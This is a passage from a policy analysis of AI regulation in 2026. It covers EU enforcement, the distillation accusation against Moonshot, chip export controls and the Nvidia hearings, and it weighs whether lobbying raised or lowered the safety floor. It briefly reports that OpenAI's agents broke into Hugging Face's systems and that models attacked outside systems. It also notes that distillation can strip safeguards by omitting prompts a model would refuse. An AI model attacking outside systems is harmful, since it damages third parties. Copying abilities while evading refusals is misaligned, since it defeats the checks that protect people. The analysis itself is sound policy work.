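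The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Both have to explain why their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions from officials.

Those questions have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

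The Commission can therefore punish a developer that published weights without adequate testing, which gives Meta a strong reason to test even without signing the code. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is much weaker once the weights are public.

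## Distillation, chips and Chinese open models

American developers that disagree about open weights share Chinese competitors. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish strong models that take paying customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and users from Meta's open models. Restricting Chinese models could help both open and closed American developers, but it would hurt companies that build products on those models, and probably Nvidia. Whether a developer's models are open or closed is therefore a poor guide to which China policy it wants.

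### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects questions that call on the abilities it wants, such as fixing software bugs, sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It discards the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to reproduce the rest, which in the simplest version means adjusting its parameters to reduce

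loss = −Σ log P(next token in the teacher's answer)

P is the probability the student assigns to each token in the teacher's answers, and the sum covers all of those tokens. If the teacher's weights are open, the developer can also copy the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives to each token, which contain more information than the text alone.

If a developer asks Anthropic's Fable 5 half a million questions and the answers average 4,000 tokens, the 2 billion output tokens cost $100,000 at the list price of $50 per million. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on them once takes about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one seven-thousandth of the computation in its original training. The developer avoids much of the expense of finding good answers through expert writers or long trial and error. It still has to pay for the original training, because the model couldn't use the answers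 without it.

In his reply to the July letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but can't close the gap completely. Distillation may also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, because the developer of the new model chooses which questions to ask the original and can leave out any that the original would refuse.

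Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Large-scale extraction applies the same technique to a competitor's service, against its terms and often through many accounts to avoid notice. These differences are hard to detect by examining the resulting model. Its size isn't a reliable sign either. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) defines distillation as using a larger model to improve a smaller one, but Kimi K3, the model allegedly trained by distillation in the 2026 dispute, was the largest open-weight model in the world.

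### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and was expected to publish the weights by 27 July, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two accusations against the company on X.

Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He described a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. The article's headline states as fact that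 Moonshot used the chips for Kimi K3, but the word "likely" shows that Kratsios was inferring their purpose.

The public evidence for distillation was thin. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June for nearly three weeks, so Moonshot would have had to collect the model's answers before then, or in the two weeks or so between its return and the unveiling of Kimi K3. That might be enough for the last stages of training, but Fable 5 is unlikely to explain most of Kimi K3's abilities. A similar writing style would prove little, because the web is full of text written by Claude models. Anthropic's account records and Moonshot's training data would be much better evidence.

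Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, although Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the government's account.

The day before Kratsios's post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. Commerce officials had already considered using the Entity List to cut off American access to several of them. But by 27 July, Tech Brew cited insiders who thought regulation was more likely than a blanket ban, and White House officials were looking for a way to stop large-scale distillation without stifling innovation.

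The accusation remains unproven, and Moonshot is now under pressure mainly over its access to chips and American models. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. This forecast suggests that Moonshot depends heavily on foreign data centres, but doesn't show that they contain chips it was forbidden to use.

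### Four remedies

The main proposals would help different companies and address different dangers.

| Remedy | Who would gain | Who opposes it | Safety problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on American use of Chinese models | American developers, open and closed | Nvidia, Replit, Anthropic and most of the industry | Hidden flaws in models that American businesses rely on |
| Rules against large-scale distillation | Developers of the best closed models | Developers trying to catch up, if the rules are broad | Dangerous abilities spreading before defenders are ready |
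| Chip export controls | American developers competing with Chinese ones | Nvidia and AMD | Powerful models beyond the reach of American law |
| Equal testing of all capable models | Closed developers, if open models cost more to test | Open developers that fear delays | Help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |

A ban on use would do the least to prevent misuse. It would bind law-abiding American companies, but criminals could still download the weights. Amodei makes this objection himself. A ban might protect a hospital from a Chinese model with a hidden flaw, but so might testing the model. American open developers would gain users from a ban, yet Meta signed the July letter against premature restrictions. It may have worried that officials who could ban Kimi K3 could later ban an American open model. Replit's Michele Catasta told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent".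 OpenAI's Greg Brockman avoided condemning the idea directly but told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

Rules against distillation have broader support, because the July letter also accepted targeted measures against unlawful copying. Kratsios drew a similar line between legitimate distillation and covert theft. Enforcing the rules would be difficult. Closed developers could check their customers' identities and share information about suspicious accounts, but a determined company can buy access through intermediaries, and a strict system would inconvenience universities and start-ups. If the rules worked, they would help safety indirectly by giving defenders more time to prepare before an open model acquired a closed model's abilities.

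Chip controls affect models that developers have yet to train, not Kimi K3's published weights, and a slower Chinese developer might still publish an equally dangerous model a year later. Equal testing is the only one of the four that would measure the danger directly. For an open model, testing would have to happen before publication, which requires cooperation from the developer and perhaps from the Chinese government. Without that cooperation, American officials could only test the model afterwards, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

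### Why Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chips

Anthropic and Nvidia can both oppose a ban on Chinese models because neither thinks a ban would advance its own main goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries most about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, and which models American companies use has little effect on that. Nvidia wants more people to run models on its chips, and a Chinese model in an American data centre needs chips as much as any other model does.

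Chip sales to China set their interests against each other. Amodei wants to end sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He cites scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computation, and argues that China can't overtake the United States without American chips because it makes too few of its own. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January that access to advanced semiconductors was the "central bottleneck" holding China back.

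Huang argues that selling abroad lets Nvidia "diffuse and spread the American technology stack", so that other countries build on American standards. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports his view that American bans have not left China short of chips. If he is right, the controls cost Nvidia sales and achieve little. Moonshot's forecast that its next model will take twice as long is evidence against him, since a company with all the chips it needed at home wouldn't expect that delay. But controls could slow China now and also encourage it to build a stronger chip industry later.

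Both positions are also good for business. Anthropic would face weaker rivals and perhaps less competition for scarce chips. Nvidia has spent heavily on lobbying for the other side, and CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) describes that effort as having overruled national security concerns.

American policy has moved between the two. From 2022, the Biden administration required licences to export certain advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A rule the next month let officials consider licences case by case. The newer Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, remained off limits.

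### The December hearings

In November 2026 Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Alice Huang had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, and Congress wanted to know whether those chips had reached China.

House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for 11 hours on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

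In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also denies giving Alice Huang confidential information or believing that she was a spy. The statement lists new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and technology to detect smuggling. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily in June 2025 and never got a formal warning from the government. But Gioino notes that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. It is still disputed whether Nvidia ignored warnings or officials failed to give them. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December.

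Nvidia's influence over the rules has also come under scrutiny. Hall (2026), in *Everyone's Missing the Biggest Bombshell in the Nvidia Scandal*, quotes a summary by the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans of an interview with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. The summary is partisan and is not a transcript. By the Republicans' account, Teter received the government's draft security conditions for H200 sales and shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. He did so to help the Commerce official who had sent him the draft, so the episode reflects on the department as well as on Nvidia.

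The scandal has revived bills that would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of these measures will pass. Supporters may attach them to the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were already lobbying in September to soften that bill's chip provisions.

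Nvidia now has less credibility in Congress when it describes its interests as America's. That matters for open weights because Huang was the July letter's best-known promoter, and his December statement again called open models important to "America's freedom to innovate". But the hearings produced no evidence about whether open models are dangerous, and Microsoft, Meta and hundreds of others can defend them without him. Trump also still supports Huang. Nvidia's more immediate loss is likely to be on exports. Members of both parties oppose it on that issue, and some of its allies on open weights have no reason to help. Meta, for example, might benefit if Chinese developers had fewer chips.

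### Would strict rules move users to Chinese models?

Companies often argue that strict American rules would help China. If testing delays an American open model or makes it too expensive to release, a start-up can download a Chinese model such as Qwen or Kimi instead. The start-up loses little, the American developer loses a user, and safety does not improve because the Chinese model has not gone through the same testing. The July letter warned of restrictions that "drive innovation overseas" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

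Switching to Chinese models is plausible, since the best ones are good, cheap and easy to obtain. But they became popular while the United States had few binding rules on AI, so their popularity is better evidence about the effects of price and availability than about those of regulation. A short test would also matter less than a long one, since a start-up might not notice a 30-day delay to a model that comes out twice a year.

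A law can also cover every model offered in a market, wherever its developer is based, as the EU's AI Act does. An American law could require cloud companies to host only models that had passed a test, so Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would compete for business customers on equal terms. That would answer much of the complaint about unfair competition. It would do less for safety, because people could still download an untested model from a foreign site and run it on their own computers. A developer with no American office or assets could also ignore a fine. Equal rules are therefore much easier to enforce on banks and hospitals than on the people most likely to misuse a model.

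### What Chinese regulators and developers require

China regulates generative AI through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have applied since August 2023 to companies offering such services to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers should be acceptable, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

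Many of those risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. The tests also mostly examine how a service answers the public, and reveal little about what someone could do with the weights after fine-tuning. The measures do not cover a developer that offers no service to the Chinese public, so they give limited protection to a foreign company that downloads a model. China's national AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance.

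Developers' own practices vary. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined international safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. That decision, its later risk framework and its delayed release of GLM-5.3's weights were all voluntary, and its competitors don't have to do the same. A Chinese developer that met every requirement at home might still have to run new tests for hacking and biological weapons to satisfy a law like the one Amodei wants.

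## Whether the competition raises or lowers the safety floor

Developers of similarly capable models face very different duties depending on where they are based, how much they earn and sometimes how they release their models. Lobbying has shaped some of these differences. Judging whether lobbying has strengthened or weakened the weakest duties requires a way to measure them.

### A formula for the floor

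A rule that a company ignores protects nobody, so a measure of the safety floor should count compliance as well as what the rules require:

floor = the smallest r × k among all developers able to build a dangerous model

Here r is how much the rules require of a developer, from 0 to 100, and k is the share of those requirements the developer meets, from 0 to 1.

Suppose three closed-weight developers (A, B and C) and one open-weight developer (D) could build such a model. A and B each meet 90% of their duties, C meets 80% and D meets 50%. The table uses invented numbers to show r × k for each company under three rules.

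| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of 20 for all | 18 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Duty of 60, open models exempt | 54 | 54 | 48 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| Duty of 30 for all | 27 | 27 | 24 | 15 | 23.25 | 15 |

Tripling the duty on the closed developers and exempting the open one more than doubles the average but lowers the floor to zero. A uniform duty of 30 raises the average less but lifts the floor to 15. Enforcement alone would raise the floor from 10 to 16 if it got D to meet 90% of the original duty of 20. The exempt company could just as easily be a small closed developer or a foreign one.

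Whether competition raises or lowers the safety floor depends on which companies are considered able to build a dangerous model. In August 2025 OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Anyone who considered OpenAI's closed model dangerous on that evidence would have had to consider the DeepSeek and Moonshot models dangerous too. As training gets cheaper, more companies can build such models, and the floor can fall even though no law has changed.

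The same rules can also protect people less from open models than from closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to estimate a model's "safety gap", the difference between its dangerous capabilities with safeguards intact and with them removed, and cites evidence that the gap widens as models grow. A law that required testing only with safeguards intact would look equally strict for open and closed developers, but it would miss more of the danger from open models.

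### How competition can lower the floor

Lawmakers often win over an opponent by exempting it or reducing its duties, as California's legislators did when they raised the revenue threshold in SB 53. This does little harm unless one of the companies that benefit can build a dangerous model, in which case the safety floor is no higher than the duties the law still imposes on that company.

Competition can also produce a stalemate. In the earlier example of a testing duty, the closed developer preferred no duty to one that exempted open models, and the open developer preferred no duty to one that covered both. If each can block the version it dislikes, no rule passes, although each company would have welcomed one of the two. Congress has considered several frontier AI bills since 2025 and passed none. Some of that delay comes from disagreements over state laws, which have little to do with open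 weights.

A pledge that every company has to sign can't be stricter than the most reluctant one will accept, and companies that sign may still make their promises conditional on what the others do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by adding conditions about what competitors do.

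Suppose three companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor has already released a similar one. If a fourth company, which made no promise, releases such a model, the other three can release theirs without breaking their promises. The developer with the weakest safety standards then lowers everyone else's standards as well as the minimum.

Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic judged its closed Opus 4 model to carry a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but DeepSeek had not shown that it was.

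### How competition can raise the floor

A company that has to pay for tests has good reason to insist that its competitors pay too. If lawmakers adopted Anthropic's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model, they would raise the safety floor by extending the duty to the companies that now have to do the least, even if Anthropic's only motive were to raise its rivals' costs.

Rivals also have reason to publicise each other's failures. Hugging Face published an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and four months later California sued OpenAI over the attack. Such exposure mainly improves compliance, because a company that expects to be caught has more reason to keep its promises. Exposing failures is easier with open models, because competitors can download and test them as they like. But accusations from an interested party can be wrong or premature.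 For example, the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model is thin.

Leading companies sometimes support a rule because they already follow it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks, and nine of these included capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The law added little work for most of those companies and more for any large developer that had published nothing, so it mainly affected the companies that had done the least.

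The political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules spread in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Congress had let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and other states later adopted them. Vogel called this the "California effect". California's market was too large for carmakers to give up, so they learned to build cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they gained if other places required it too, because competitors without it would have to catch up. German carmakers, which sold many cars in the United States, were more willing than French or Italian ones to accept strict limits in Europe.

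Something similar has happened with AI. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match much of SB 53, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed basing a federal law on the state rules. But New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, so copying California lowered the standard there. Vogel's mechanism also depends on companies wanting access to the market. Carmakers have to bring their cars into California to earn money from selling them there. But open weights cross borders at almost no cost, and a developer that earns nothing in California loses little by ignoring its rules. Alibaba and Z.ai do sell access to their models abroad, which gives foreign regulators some influence over them.

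### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a modest rule can do harm, contrary to the assumption behind these mechanisms that it is at worst useless. As in the openness game described earlier, the players are a regulator, a generalist that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it.

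The regulator moves first, setting a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The generalist then decides how much safety to build into its model. The specialist can add more but can't take any away. Finally, they share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. The full game also includes performance, but the main result already appears in a version with safety alone. With the constants for cost and revenue set to 1, the payoffs are

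generalist's payoff = δ × β₁ − β₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the generalist's model, β₁ is the safety of the finished product, and δ is the generalist's share of the revenue. The squared terms are costs, which rise faster and faster as a company adds safety.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist builds its model to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Then the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, just below the 0.5 it would have reached anyway. The generalist realises that the specialist must meet this standard regardless, so it spends nothing on safety. The specialist supplies all 0.49 because it still makes a tiny profit.

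| Rule | Generalist's safety level | Finished product's safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a standard of 0.4 reduces its safety by a fifth. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by carrying on as before, so the rule has no effect. A standard above 0.5 makes the product safer, unless it is so strict that the companies give up on the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule aimed only at the specialist will make the product less safe whenever both companies get part of the revenue.

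The last row of the table shows why companies might ask to be regulated. Both earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe. Promising each other to invest would not achieve this, because the specialist would gain by doing less once the generalist had spent its money. A rule that binds both prevents the specialist from cutting back. In their June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues add that regulation does not backfire when it sets a standard only for the generalist.

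Meta and Google have asked for rules that focus on how people use models. In the game, weak rules of this kind backfire when they require nothing of the original developer. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares them to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while suppliers have no duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this problem by putting their duties on the original developer.

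The game fits open weights less well. If an open-weight developer takes no share of the specialist's revenue, it has no reason in the game to invest in safety, with or without a rule. Real specialists can also remove safeguards, which the players in the game can't do. Laufer and colleagues mention this in a footnote and leave the effects of openness to later work. Laufer also says that the model does not measure any existing law. It shows only that a weak rule can do harm. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* argues that weak rules can't do much about AI systems with the wrong goals but can still help slightly.

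### What companies do when the rules are weak

Several groups have scored companies' conduct, though most of the scores depend on what the companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no questions, then answered them for 16 companies using the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a scale with a top mark of 4.3.

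| Company | Wang and colleagues: promises kept | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | — |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | — |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | — |
| xAI | — | 16% | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | — | — | 0.88 |
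| Alibaba | — | — | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | — | — | 0.47 |
| Mistral | — | — | 0.33 |

The top six companies in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on safety practices. But its members are also rich, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, in July 2023, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from the effects of wealth or signing early.

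Companies did worst on protecting their weights from theft, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some may have good security but prefer not to describe it. The low score still matters to the dispute over open weights, because keeping a model closed achieves little if a thief copies it and runs it without the developer's filters or monitoring.

Vague promises are also easier to keep. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version left them out. xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. In Stelling and colleagues' study of frameworks, the median score was 18%. They calculated that a company could reach 54% by matching the best existing practice among its competitors on each criterion, so technical limits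 don't fully explain the low scores.

This weakens laws that rely on companies' own frameworks. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework, and a company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less. A large developer therefore partly sets its own r in the formula.

Developers also revise their safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR counted eight company policies that set conditions for halting development, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and later reached version 3.4. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A comparison made only a year ago may therefore overstate how firm the industry's commitments are.

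### Release strategy, size and wealth

Closed-weight developers lead all three rankings. This could be because developers that publish weights tend to be less careful, or because the leading closed developers have larger safety teams and more people to write documents. Comparing companies of similar size helps separate the two explanations.

Among large companies in the White House study, Meta, which published its best models at the time, scored the same as Amazon, which mostly did not. Among start-ups, Inflection, whose models were closed, tied at 36.7% with Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generators. In the study of frameworks, Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind. Wealth alone doesn't explain the scores either. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last in the White House study with 13%, although it had joined only five months before the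 study stopped collecting evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's index gives more support to the idea that open developers do less on safety. Four of its bottom five companies are best known for open models, and Mistral comes last although it signed the full European code. But none of the nine companies is a small closed developer, so the index can't separate the effect of size from that of release strategy. xAI, which sells access to its strongest models and is well funded, ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba. One indicator is whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and an open-weight developer can hardly score well on that. Others concern a company's political positions, such as its engagement with safety legislation.

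Small open-weight developers have also been slower to publish frameworks. Companies that agreed to the commitments launched at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not done so by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All but Inflection publish weights. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since helped write a risk framework for open-weight models.

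Release strategy matters more for the safeguards that open models specifically need. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, none described a staged release, and the only tampering tests reported were OpenAI's on gpt-oss. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM all had the money for tampering tests but reported none, though some may have run them without reporting it. These companies take more precautions overall than small developers, but they seem to take few of the extra ones that publishing weights calls for.

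### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

The table compares each change with the rules in force just before it. The last column gives the confidence in the judgement about alliances, not in the facts of the change.

| Change | Strictness | Coverage | Likely role of alliances | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 vetoed, September 2024 | No change | No change | Open and closed developers both opposed the bill | Medium |
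| Biden's AI order rescinded, January 2025 | Looser | Narrower | Unclear | Low |
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | Stricter | Wider | Companies influenced details | Low |
| California's SB 53 signed, September 2025 | Stricter | Wider, with lighter duties for smaller companies | Anthropic supported it; opponents narrowed it | Medium |
| New York's RAISE Act rewritten, March 2026 | Stricter than no law, looser than the first text | Wider than no law, narrower than the first text | Opponents probably weakened it | Medium |
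| Executive order on testing, June 2026 | Slightly stricter, but voluntary | Wider | Industry helped cut the review from 90 days to 30 | Medium |
| Export controls on Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | Much stricter for nearly three weeks | One company | Probably none | Medium |
| Illinois's SB 315 signed, July 2026 | Stricter | Wider | Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it | Medium |
| Federal review framework, August 2026 | Slightly stricter, but voluntary | Closed models only | Open-weight companies may have won the exemption | Low |
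| EU enforcement powers begin, August 2026 | Stricter | No change | Little, since the AI Act had fixed the date | High |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Slightly stricter, but voluntary | Six companies, open and closed | The signatories set the standards together | Medium |

Since the beginning of 2025, most changes to the safety rules have made them stricter. Companies more often weakened a rule than blocked it. The largest developers had almost no binding safety duties in 2024, but several jurisdictions now require them to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

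The average requirement has probably risen considerably while the floor has barely moved. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the computation that triggers Europe's main safety duties, and the American thresholds are higher still. If a developer built a dangerous model with that little computation, none of those duties would apply automatically, although the European Commission could impose the European ones by designating the model. China's binding rules mostly concern the content that AI services provide to the public. This pattern resembles the second row of the invented example, with a compute threshold in place of the exemption for open models.

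Defenders of open weights and leaders of closed developers took the same side in several of these disputes, including those over SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. The companies' shared dislike of strict rules therefore explains more of the rows in the table than their rivalry does. The clearest exception is the August framework, which treats open and closed models differently, but the evidence about lobbying is also among the weakest for that row.

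### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe the rules governments would have written without company lobbying. One substitute is to compare early and final drafts, as the table does for the executive order and the RAISE Act. This may exaggerate the companies' influence, because officials sometimes open with more than they expect to get. It also can't show what other groups prevented. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act more than the state's own technology lobby had asked, so either someone else influenced her or she had her own reasons.

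California offers a better comparison because SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the first and signed the second a year later. SB 53 created no new liability and had the support of a leading developer. Opposition to SB 1047 may therefore have delayed the law by a year and kept a duty of care out of it. However, Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, and the expert group he convened afterwards influenced SB 53.

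The security incidents of 2026 explain some of the later changes. The testing order followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and the September accord followed several cases in which models attacked outside systems. But California had passed SB 53 and New York's governor had agreed to a version of the RAISE Act by the end of 2025, so the incidents can't have caused either law. The incidents also didn't consistently help one side. Supporters of mandatory testing cited the attack on Hugging Face, and Nvidia cited the same attack as a reason not to restrict open models.

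Public opinion is harder to separate from lobbying because each affects the other. The votes against data centres in November 2026 and the campaigning on AI by politicians of both parties probably made Congress more willing to consider strict bills. But a voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may have no view on how companies should test models for biological risks, so the votes are weak evidence of which models voters want the law to cover.

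Companies also adjust their positions as laws change. OpenAI first proposed a voluntary federal scheme, then proposed a federal law after California and New York had passed their own. Its support might help such a law pass, or OpenAI might have concluded that a law was coming and that supporting one would give it more say over the text.
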